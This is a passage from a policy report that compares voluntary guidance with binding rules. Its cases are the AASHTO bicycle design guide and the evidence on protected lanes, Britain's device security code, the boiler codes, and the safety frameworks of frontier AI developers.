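There was little new research to check the guide against. The federal government closed its bicycle programme in 1983 and moved Lemieux to a group that designed road surfaces. He recalled that his superiors believed road taxes belonged to the motorists who paid them. The most cited American study of the decade looked at two painted lanes in Madison, Wisconsin. *The impact of transportation infrastructure on bicycling injuries and crashes*, a review of the literature, notes that the Madison researchers had data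 on only 87 crashes at the study sites. Crashes increased in the first year, mainly beside a lane on the left of a one-way street, but the researchers found no significant long-term effect.

Engineers also had trouble getting the older studies, which existed only on paper. Forester's books were easier to get. He cited research from the 1970s as proof that separating cyclists from motor traffic in any way was dangerous. But Schultheiss and colleagues report that those studies had found fewer crashes on streets with bike lanes than on streets without them.

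Research funding returned after the federal transport act of 1991, which also required every state to appoint a bicycle and pedestrian coordinator. More people therefore reviewed the 1999 edition. Its draft used a classification of cyclists from a 1994 FHWA report, which had estimated that 95 per cent were casual riders or children and recommended designing for them. Forester objected that this meant designing for "the least competent possible users". AASHTO dropped the classification from the final text, though no source shows that it did so because of him.

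By the 2012 edition, the advice persisted partly because of its own influence. Toole, Mongelli and colleagues (2010) explain in *Revising the AASHTO Guide for the Development of Bicycle Facilities* that they started from the 1999 text and revised it through three drafts, with a supervising panel reviewing each one. They had also read foreign manuals, including CROW's. Their first draft had a chapter called "Design Issues on the Horizon", with basic information on protected lanes, green paint and other new treatments.

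The panel cut the chapter because the designs were new and researchers had not yet studied them extensively. On its own, that is a good reason, since a national guide that recommends untested designs can spread mistakes. But American engineers had few protected lanes to study partly because AASHTO had advised against building them since 1981. Another concern was that the chapter would contradict passages elsewhere in the guide that still opposed separation.

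Forester's influence on the guide's text is well documented, but federal officials and many highway engineers had their own reasons for not spending money or road space on cyclists, and Davis had neglected its protected lanes without his influence. Some writers still give him most of the blame. Streetsblog SF's *R.I.P. Bike Lane Hater John Forester, a Worthy Adversary* (2020) holds him largely responsible for decades of missing bike lanes and the deaths that followed.

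### How safe are protected lanes?

Whether AASHTO was wrong depends partly on crash evidence, and much of the early evidence was about other things, such as sidewalk riding. A 1994 study of collisions in Palo Alto by Wachtel and Lewiston found that cyclists on the sidewalk had 1.8 times the risk of cyclists on the road, and that riding against traffic multiplied the risk by 3.6. Vehicular cyclists cited the study widely.

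Wachtel and Lewiston had counted only collisions at junctions, leaving out the 26 per cent that happened elsewhere. Lusk and other researchers reanalysed the data in 2011 with all the collisions and found no significant difference in risk between sidewalk and road. Cyclists who rode on the sidewalk in the direction of traffic had half the risk of those on the road. Neither analysis is strong evidence about protected lanes, because a sidewalk has no markings, signals or sight lines designed for bicycles. The danger of riding against traffic is more relevant, because half the users of a two-way lane on one side of a street have to ride that way.

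#### The North American studies

In 2011 Lusk and several co-authors compared six two-way protected lanes in Montreal with nearby streets. The injury rate was 28 per cent lower on the streets with lanes. *Cycle Tracks are NINE TIMES safer than roads*, which discusses the study sceptically, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15 to 40 per cent for the reduction. The researchers presented the result as a direct challenge to AASHTO, according to Streetsblog SF's *When Will AASHTO Revise Its Policy Against Separated Bike Lanes* (2011).

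The main objection to this study is that something other than the lane may explain the difference, a problem known as confounding. Schimek (2014) points out in *A Review of the Evidence on Cycle Track Safety* that two of the safest lanes were on quiet residential streets with a 30 km/h speed limit, while the comparison streets had more and faster traffic. Driving was also much safer on those two streets, and a bike lane is unlikely to have caused that. The researchers replied that no ideally matched streets existed.

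Lusk and colleagues then looked for protected lanes across the United States and found 19 with usable data, which totalled only 34 km. Police and local officials had recorded 55 collisions between bicycles and motor vehicles on these lanes. The researchers estimated the distance cycled from bicycle counts, some lasting only an hour, and calculated a rate of 2.3 collisions per million kilometres cycled, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.0. Published rates for cycling on American roads ranged from about 4 to 54.

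In a letter to the journal, *Cycle track safety remains unproven* (2013), Schimek argues that only five of the 19 were real urban protected lanes, four in New York and one in Minneapolis. These five averaged 11.3 junctions per kilometre, against 1.7 for the rest, many of which were suburban or rural paths. The collision rate was 7.0 per million kilometres on the five and 0.6 on the others. The study's own data support the objection, since the five lanes had 45 of the 55 collisions but only about 27 per cent of the cycling. Most of the comparison rates also came from cyclists' own reports, which include many injuries that the police never hear about. The researchers replied to the letter in the same issue with *Lusk et al. respond*.

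A Canadian team led by Kay Teschke controlled better for differences between cyclists. They interviewed 690 adults treated at hospitals in Toronto and Vancouver for cycling injuries in 2008 and 2009. They compared each injury site with random points on the same trip. If protected lanes made up 10 per cent of the random points but only 5 per cent of the injury sites, that would suggest they halved the risk. Because the method compares each cyclist only with themselves, differences in how cautiously people ride cannot distort the result.

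Teschke's team found that protected lanes had about one ninth the risk of major streets with parked cars and no bike lane. But Schimek learned from Teschke that this result came from four places, all in Vancouver. One was a bridge with junctions only at its ends, and two were parts of a seaside path with no junctions. The fourth, on Carrall Street, had five junctions in 600 metres. The study is good evidence that separation protects cyclists where no cars cross their path, but weaker evidence about ordinary city streets.

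#### What happens at junctions

Copenhagen provides the most detailed evidence on junctions. Søren Jensen, working for a Danish consulting firm, examined 20.6 km of one-way protected lanes that the city had built between 1978 and 2003. He compared the number of crashes the police recorded with an estimate of how many would have happened without the lanes. The estimate allowed for citywide trends and for changes in traffic on each street. Schimek's *The Safety of Separated Bike Lanes* reproduces the figures, which include a small share of mopeds.

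| Type of crash | Expected without the lanes | Recorded with the lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, bicycle and motor vehicle | 164 | 57 |
| Bicycle and parked vehicle | 78 | 46 |
| Bicycle turning left | 80 | 43 |
| Motor vehicle turning right | 104 | 282 |
| Motor vehicle turning left | 119 | 161 |
| Bicycle and pedestrian | 77 | 198 |
| Two bicycles | 27 | 72 |
| All crashes, including other types | 893 | 1,105 |

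Between junctions, the lanes worked as intended, and cars hit far fewer cyclists from behind. But collisions with turning cars increased by more than these rear-end collisions fell, and so did collisions with pedestrians, many of whom were getting on or off buses. Injuries to cyclists rose 24 per cent at junctions. They fell 13 per cent between junctions and rose 10 per cent overall, but neither change was statistically significant.

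Older Dutch data show a similar pattern. In a study of 5,763 injury crashes in 14 municipalities in the 1970s, cyclists on protected lanes had 24 per cent less risk between junctions than cyclists in mixed traffic, but 32 per cent more at junctions. The researchers suggested that the cyclists surprised drivers who had not seen them before the junction.

In his review, Schimek concludes that only four studies used a valid method and had enough relevant data, and that all four found protected lanes made cycling less safe. This seriously challenges the claim that research has settled the matter. However, the Danish and Dutch studies he describes mostly cover lanes from the 1970s to the 1990s. Schultheiss and colleagues cite a later Dutch study of junctions without traffic signals that found one-way protected lanes significantly safer than painted lanes or no lane.

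Junction design has also changed. In 2011 the Danish transport ministry advised engineers to give cyclists their own signal phase, or to end the protected lane before the junction so that drivers and cyclists can see each other. These measures have not removed the danger. In 2014 Danish authorities were still working on a strategy to prevent collisions with right-turning lorries, and such lorries were killing about ten cyclists a year in the Netherlands.

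#### Newer American research

American cities have since built enough protected lanes for larger studies. FHWA's *Proven Safety Countermeasures* (2024) reports that adding flexible posts to a painted or buffered lane can reduce collisions between bicycles and vehicles by up to 53 per cent. The figure compares two kinds of bike lane, so it does not show how safe either is relative to a street without one.

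*Safety Evaluation of On-Street Bicycle Facility Design Features* (National Academies, 2025) used crash records from seven American areas and concluded that painted, buffered and protected lanes all reduce crashes between junctions. It did not evaluate junctions. Its researchers stress that 59 per cent of fatal bicycle crashes in the United States happen away from junctions, but that national figure is weak evidence about slow city streets, where cars seldom run into cyclists from behind.

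The National Academies study also shows how much safety findings depend on estimates of the number of cyclists. On Seattle streets that got protected lanes in 2018 and 2019, the average number of crashes barely changed, from 0.083 before to 0.089 after. The researchers had too few bicycle counts to measure how many more people were cycling, so they estimated the increase with a statistical model. If many more people used the new lanes, each cyclist was safer, but crash counts alone do not show this.

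Other changes in a city can mislead researchers too. Streetsblog USA's *Protect Yourself* (2019) describes a study of 13 years of crash data that linked physical barriers to lower death rates. The researchers had to account for gentrification, because safety had improved most in neighbourhoods that were becoming richer.

Overall, the evidence supports protected lanes on busy or fast streets if engineers design the junctions well, but it is weaker for streets with many driveways and side roads. It does not justify the word "never", and AASHTO had almost none of this evidence in 1981.

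### How NACTO and the cities broke the deadlock

In the 2000s, cities such as New York, Washington and Chicago began building protected lanes without waiting for AASHTO. Streetsblog California's *A Brief History of How American Transportation Engineers Resisted Bike Lanes* (2018) describes the cities as filling a vacuum that AASHTO had left. Some tried bicycle signals and coloured lanes through the MUTCD's process for experiments. In 2011 NACTO collected the cities' designs, including protected lanes, in its own bikeway guide. A year later AASHTO published the new edition of its guide without the chapter that its panel had cut.

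New York reported that crashes with injuries fell by 30 per cent on Eighth Avenue, 56 per cent on Ninth Avenue and 62 per cent on Prospect Park West after it installed protected lanes. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Still, engineers in other American cities could no longer say that the design was untried in the United States. New York's lanes also supplied most of the urban data in the 2013 study by Lusk and colleagues.

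NACTO could publish a rival guide because nobody needed AASHTO's permission to publish one and AASHTO's bicycle guide was not part of federal regulation. FHWA's support in 2013 then made NACTO's guide easier to use. Massachusetts and FHWA followed with their own guides to separated lanes in 2015, and AASHTO built on FHWA's guide in its 2024 chapter on choosing a bikeway.

AASHTO's silence still did harm in the meantime. In Streetsblog USA's *Key Design Guide to Finally Include Protected Bike Lanes*, a report on the 2018 draft, the transport planner Conor Semler recalled that people who did not want to do anything for cyclists had always pointed to AASHTO's guide. According to the article, cities with little money or cautious engineers were the most likely to use the guide as an excuse. When the article appeared, the final version was expected the following year, but AASHTO took six years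 to publish it.

The competing guides now largely agree. The National Academies' *On-Street Bicycle Facility Design Features* (2025) reports that NACTO, AASHTO and FHWA typically recommend considering a protected lane where more than 6,000 vehicles a day travel faster than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). In 2024 AASHTO said it had "set aside" the vehicular cycling philosophy of earlier editions of its guide.

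It is hard to say how much of this NACTO caused. The National Academies researchers credit NACTO's guide, together with rising deaths and pressure from cyclists, for the spread of separated lanes in North America. AASHTO might have changed its advice anyway as research accumulated, but much of that research depended on lanes that cities had built against AASHTO's advice.

Competition between guides does not guarantee better ones. An engineer could choose whichever guide has the weakest requirements, and a rival guide can also be wrong. If Schimek is right about the recent studies, NACTO and FHWA have repeated AASHTO's mistake in the opposite direction by recommending a design before anyone had shown that it was safe. The advantage of several guides is that cities try different designs, which makes it easier to find out which guide was right.

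### What if the mistaken guide is binding?

Mistakes in a design guide are much harder to escape when the guidance is binding, as it was in California. Elsewhere, a city with a willing engineer could often depart from AASHTO's advice on its own streets, but California's cities had to follow Caltrans's criteria until the legislature changed the law in 2014. If an AI safety standard is made binding while the evidence is still limited, its mistakes could be just as hard to escape.

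The MUTCD is binding nationwide, and no city can adopt a rival to it. In *Rewriting Our Nation's Deadly Traffic Manual* (2021), the law professors Sara Bronin and Gregory Shill argued that the manual puts fast motor traffic ahead of the safety of people outside cars. They criticised setting speed limits near the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay below, because this lets fast drivers push the limit up. They also criticised the influence of the private committee that advises FHWA on the text. FHWA has the final say, but Bronin and Shill wanted it to rewrite the manual more independently.

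There is still a good argument for a single manual. Drivers cross city and state borders, and they need to recognise a stop sign or a red light at once. A city can vary the width of a bike lane without confusing anyone, but it cannot safely invent its own traffic signals. This is a good reason to make signs and signals uniform, but a much weaker reason to use the same manual to decide how fast cars should go or how many pedestrians must be waiting before a street gets a crossing signal.

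FHWA released the eleventh edition of the MUTCD while AASHTO's 2024 bicycle guide was already in production, so AASHTO warns that a few of the signs, signals or markings in the guide may not match the new rules. Where they differ, engineers have to follow the MUTCD, even if the guide's design is safer.

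## Has voluntary guidance for other technologies become law, and how much of it survived?

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines on the security of internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, speakers and baby monitors. Five and a half years later, three of the thirteen became legal duties, two of them in a much weaker form. In the United States, by contrast, Massachusetts made boiler safety rules before engineers wrote a national standard, which other states then adopted.

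### How the British device security code became law

Many internet-connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT) came with the same factory user name and password, such as "admin, admin", so attackers could easily break into them and use them to flood websites with traffic. The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) asked manufacturers to stop using default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated. It put these three guidelines first because they would bring "the largest security benefits in the short term". The other ten included encrypting data, closing unused connections and making it easy to delete personal information.

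The code was more like a design guide than a standard, because it described results and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, then turned it into standards. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey of manufacturers for the British science and technology department, gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
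| March 2018 | Government proposes the code |
| October 2018 | Government publishes the final code |
| February 2019 | ETSI publishes a technical specification, TS 103 645 |
| 2019 | Government consults on making some guidelines mandatory |
| June 2020 | ETSI publishes a European standard, EN 303 645, with thirteen requirements that mirror the code |
| November 2021 | Government introduces a bill in Parliament |
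| December 2022 | The bill becomes the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act |
| September 2023 | A minister signs regulations setting out the duties |
| 29 April 2024 | The duties take effect |

The government soon decided to make part of the voluntary code mandatory. It held a consultation in 2019 and decided in 2020 to mandate the top three guidelines, according to *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021), a study of smart home security. Weak incentives prompted the decision more than any particular attack did. *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of security labels for devices, cites a report in which the British government argued against self-regulation because companies had too little to gain from good security. Shoppers cannot easily tell a secure camera from an insecure one, so a manufacturer that spends more on security may not sell more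 cameras.

The government wrote both the code and the law, so it could choose which guidelines to enforce. FHWA had less freedom with the Green Book, because AASHTO wrote the guide and FHWA cited all of it.

### What the law kept from the code

The government set out the duties in a regulation, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023).

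| Subject | What the code asked for | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique passwords, with no reset to a shared default | Passwords unique to each product or chosen by the user |
| Security flaws | A public contact point, and timely action on reports | A public contact point, and a statement of when people will get a reply and progress updates |
| Updates | Updatable software, timely updates and a published support period | A published minimum support period with an end date |
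| The other ten guidelines | Encryption, secure storage, resilience to outages and so on | No duty in this regulation |

The password rule survived best. It is more precise than the code in some ways, because it forbids sequences such as "password1" and "password2" and restricts passwords based on serial numbers. But it does not apply while a product is in its factory default state, so a manufacturer can probably still ship devices with a shared password if buyers have to replace it during set-up.

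The other two duties mainly require companies to publish information. A manufacturer must tell people how to report a flaw, but the regulation does not require it to fix one. It must also announce how long it will supply security updates and may not shorten that period later, but it can choose a short one. *How long will your smart tech last?*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that Beko promised one year of support for its smart tumble dryers, while Bosch and Miele promised ten.

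By a simple count, British product security law incorporated three of the thirteen guidelines, or 23 per cent. A fourth, on personal data, already restated data protection law. The other nine are still voluntary under the product security law.

An inspector can check a published contact address or end date in minutes, but would find it much harder to decide whether a device has "minimised exposed attack surfaces" (the sixth guideline) or is resilient enough to power cuts. This may help explain why the government started with the first three guidelines, though its stated reason was their security benefit.

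Schedule 2 of the regulation treats a manufacturer as complying with the password duty if it meets the matching provisions of ETSI's standard, EN 303 645. This is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that follow a named standard. The regulation cites the version of 19 June 2020, so a new edition would not count until the government amended the law. The Green Book has the same problem. In December 2025 the government added a Japanese and a Singaporean security labelling scheme to the regulation, also in fixed versions.

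### Did manufacturers follow the code before it was law?

Most did not, at least on reporting security flaws. Copper Horse, a security firm, has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular connected devices around the world give researchers a way to report problems. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, report these results:

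| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share fell in 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their sample. It rose by almost 12 percentage points in 2024, when the British law took effect, compared with about 3 to 6 points in the other years with a rise. The larger rise suggests that the law made a difference, but the change of sample makes the size of the effect uncertain. The figures after 2020 also do not show purely voluntary behaviour, because manufacturers knew by then that the government planned to legislate.

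Just before the duties took effect, DSIT's researchers asked manufacturers about all three. They had identified 394 manufacturers, of which 33 took part. Of those 33, 52 per cent had introduced the password requirement for all their products, 58 per cent had a contact point, and 27 per cent published their update periods. The true figures were probably lower, because some manufacturers declined to take part for fear of the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. When the researchers looked for public evidence from 70 companies, they found a compliant contact point at only about a third.

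Makers of devices for businesses did much better, even without this law. Panesar and colleagues found a disclosure policy at 44 of 48 such companies. Business customers may ask about security before they buy, which would give manufacturers an incentive that the consumer market lacks. The sample is small and the researchers added no new companies in 2025, but the result suggests that voluntary guidance can work where buyers insist on it.

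### Do they follow it now?

Compliance has improved but is far from complete. In 2025 only 27.7 per cent of the manufacturers in Copper Horse's worldwide sample had both a reporting policy and the timescales that British law requires. Many of these manufacturers may not sell in Britain, so Copper Horse also checked the makers of popular products at particular retailers. At British retailers, 86 per cent of them had a reporting policy, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

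The share at American retailers rose even faster, from 45 to 77 per cent, although British law does not apply there. International brands may have adopted one policy for every country, in which case the British law helped American customers too. The researchers also changed how many manufacturers they checked at each shop, so part of the rise may come from that change.

Having a policy does not ensure that anyone can use it. Tefal printed the address of its disclosure policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

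Within days of the law taking effect, Which? checked the update-period policies of 128 brands. It judged 76 policies compliant and 23 unclear. For the other 29 brands (23 per cent), it found no policy or got no reply. In an earlier Which? survey, *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates*, 58 per cent of brands had no policy, did not answer or refused to comment. Which? had campaigned for the law and wanted stricter rules, but its figures still suggest that many brands acted once they faced a deadline.

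Sellers on online marketplaces did much worse. In *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, Which? judged that 248 of 282 listings, or 88 per cent, broke the rule on update periods. Most of these products were unbranded, so they had no company website where a policy could appear. Fines are also unlikely to deter manufacturers that nobody can identify.

The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, OPSS assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 disclosure policies in its second year of enforcement, while "building evidence for future enforcement". Its published list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 includes orders about toys, cables and doors, but none under the device security law. OPSS says it supported companies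 in correcting problems, which may be a sensible way to introduce a new law but gives companies that do not yet comply little reason to hurry.

Some manufacturers had practical reasons for delay. The law applied to devices already in warehouses and shops, and DSIT's researchers heard that companies might have to scrap stock they could not make compliant. New editions of the Green Book do not cause this problem because they do not require changes to existing roads.

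### Boilers: one state's law came before the national standard

About 100,000 steam boilers were in service in the United States by 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after ASME's founding in 1880, an average of at least one a year for every 500 boilers. Users often raised the pressure to get more work out of a boiler, and a typical setting rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Inspections were random and operating guidelines did not exist, according to Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), from a company that fabricates pipes.

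Even so, no state had a legal code for boilers. ASME's *Engineering History* credits the Grover Shoe Factory disaster with changing this. On 10 March 1905 the factory, in Brockton, Massachusetts, was using an old boiler while its newer one was under maintenance. The old boiler exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed on the workers, and burning coals and broken gas pipes set it on fire. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

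Massachusetts set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The first edition of ASME's own code, dated 1914, appeared in 1915 as a single 114-page book. Invention & Technology's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* describes it as the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers.

The law therefore came before the standard in Massachusetts, but after it in the states that later adopted ASME's code. Each state had to adopt the code separately because ASME, like AASHTO, could not force anyone to follow its publications. A shared code also suited manufacturers that sold boilers in several states. If each state had written its own rules, as Massachusetts did, a boiler that was legal in one state might have been illegal in the next.

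Thousands of explosions had not led any state to act, so the number of accidents does not explain the timing. ASME's historians argue that earlier explosions did only local damage and drew little attention, while the Brockton explosion killed many people at once, in a way anyone could understand. This is plausible, but the organisation that produced the code wrote these histories long afterwards. The histories do not show that Massachusetts would have done nothing without the disaster, and even after it the rules took three years.

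Device security had no obvious disaster comparable to Brockton. The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice, and the resulting attack may hit a company in another country. The British government legislated anyway, so guidance can become law without a disaster. But the law kept only a small part of the government's voluntary code, and a disaster might have created pressure to keep more.

### How far has Britain's AI security code travelled?

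In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and ETSI again turned British guidance into a standard. In a presentation on ETSI's AI work, Cadzow describes its specification TS 104 223 as based on the public consultation for the British code. ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April. Its 13 principles cover five phases in the life of an AI system and expand into 72 provisions that a company can track.

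ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in December as a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* from techUK, a British technology trade association. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations voted to approve the standard.

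A European standard is not a law. Estonia's standards body adopted this one as a national standard from 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. On that evidence, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity with any EU law. No British law is known to make the standard mandatory either, so by late 2026 it appears to have reached about the same stage as the device standard in mid-2020.

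ETSI took about twenty months to turn the final device code into a European standard, but less than a year to do the same for AI. Standards bodies can evidently move faster when a government has already drafted the text. Almost four years then passed before the device law took effect. At that pace, the AI standard would become binding in about October 2029, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

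The standard also deals only with protecting AI systems from attack, which is just part of what people mean by AI safety. It would be relevant if someone tried to steal a model, but much less so if the model gave a user dangerous advice.

### Why is it hard to find guides that never became law?

The device code and the boiler code are well documented partly because they succeeded. ASME still publishes its code and has good reason to tell how the code began. An organisation whose guidance nobody adopted may not survive to write a history. These two cases were chosen because they ended in law, so they cannot show how often voluntary guidance becomes binding, and any estimate based on them would be too high.

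Some of the successes were also partial failures. Eight years after the British government published its device code, nine of the code's thirteen guidelines are still not duties under the country's product security law. The American guidelines on accessible streets are still not binding on most sidewalks.

Guidance can also be useful without becoming law. A manufacturer may encrypt its data because the code or ETSI's standard recommends it. The government may have been right to leave some guidelines voluntary. It still uses voluntary codes as a first step. techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) reports that the British government has proposed one for business devices that the 2022 Act does not cover.

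The nine guidelines may still become law. In August 2026, officials were asking businesses how the device law was working as part of an interim review, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), a notice from an industry association. The government must publish its first full review by the end of April 2029.

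## What do voluntary frontier AI standards require, and do companies keep to them?

ETSI's AI security standard covers attacks on a model. The documents about what a powerful model might do, or help someone do, come mainly from the companies that build such models. The companies have kept some of the promises in these documents, though doing so was a real burden, and have loosened others. Outsiders can check few of the judgements that matter most.

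### Who writes the documents?

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported. According to the summary in the AI policy database AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, under which companies should manage the severe risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods.

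Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one update, when more companies joined.

The idea of such frameworks is older than the summit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed it in 2023, and a developer first tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Three of them matter most here:

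- Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The latest is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.
- OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and its second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and senior managers can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI says it takes in feedback from academics, independent experts and the US government where appropriate. It also drew on Meta's framework for some of its criteria.
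- Google DeepMind has issued four versions since May 2024, most recently Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and reviews the text at least once a year. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the third version for the company, wrote that it built on work with outside experts.

None of these companies gives outsiders a vote on its standards. By contrast, CROW negotiates its guidelines with the cyclists' union and the freight carriers, and AASHTO has the states vote on its guides. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its standards by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to comment beforehand.

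The companies also write guidance together through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and other leading developers started it in 2023, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Google DeepMind lists the forum's technical reports among the work that informed its framework. Like AASHTO, the forum is made up of the organisations that will use its advice.

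Public bodies wrote the two broader documents. Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST held workshops and invited comments on drafts before publishing it in January 2023. The framework sorts its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST planned a formal review by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House told it to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

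ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Experts from national standards bodies drafted it in a joint committee, and the national bodies voted on it. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. An auditor can certify that a company has the required policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, but the certificate doesn't show whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon. ISO, IEC and NIST don't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

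### How do three companies word the same requirement?

All three companies say they look for dangerous abilities in their models, but they commit themselves to different things.

| Developer | What it commits to | Where it keeps discretion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test models within the framework's scope during development and before deployment | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
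| Google DeepMind | Assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment | Whether a release is low-risk enough to skip the assessment, and whether a later version needs a new one |
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Whether a new model is significantly more capable |

OpenAI's wording is the closest to a plain rule about testing before release. Google DeepMind's wording includes a footnote that exempts low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers. The main commitment in Anthropic's scaling policy is a regular report on all its public models, though the company also publishes a "system card", a report on a model's abilities and safety, with each release.

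If Google slightly improves a model it has already released, it needs a full new assessment only if the new version has gained meaningful abilities and those abilities undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. Google's staff check both conditions. If Anthropic made a similar change, it could wait for its next Risk Report. Both arrangements are reasonable for minor updates, since a full assessment takes time, but each company decides which of its updates are minor.

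The companies' standards also let them consider what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* links this clause to growing competition. Google DeepMind may count a release as adding little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker protections. Anthropic recommends strict measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

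These clauses have some justification, because holding back one more model may protect nobody if a dangerous ability is already freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

### What could an outsider check?

Commitments about dates and documents are the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months of the last one, marked its redactions, and recorded a change to its policy. These commitments resemble the British device law's duties to publish a contact address and an end date for updates.

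The quality of a test is much harder to judge. According to METR, the frameworks commonly include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's abilities. To check whether the testers tried hard enough, an outsider would need access to the model, and often to a version without its safeguards. When OpenAI published cyberattack results for its model Astra in September 2026, it noted that they came from a special access programme for defenders and not from the default product, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced them.

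Anthropic has the most detailed plan for outside review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see the Risk Report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its conclusions. But the policy requires this review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a model can automate AI research to a defined degree and the public report omits important information.

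About once a year, a separate review assesses whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Staff provide another check, because Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them and lets them report breaches anonymously. Until July 2026, it promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it changed this because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

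### Which commitments did companies loosen or miss?

Companies already had a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments before the Seoul summit. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of the four had not given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

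The Seoul deadline produced more action. OpenAI (2025) published an account of its progress shortly before the Paris summit, but a company's report on itself is weak evidence. METR's later count of twelve published frameworks is more useful. At least 16 companies had signed, so at least four had not published a framework that METR counted.

Whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment can depend on how its terms are defined, as a dispute over Google shows. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" release and published the first safety report about three weeks later. *Time* reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

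More often, companies have changed the commitment itself. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped a rule against releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under the new version, it can release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit also applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Experts disagreed about the result. A review called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer and better organised, but a weak commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

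Anthropic made several smaller changes before a large one. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before building models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the change was a technical correction or was made to fit the product.

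The larger change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy requires a delay only for models able to automate AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

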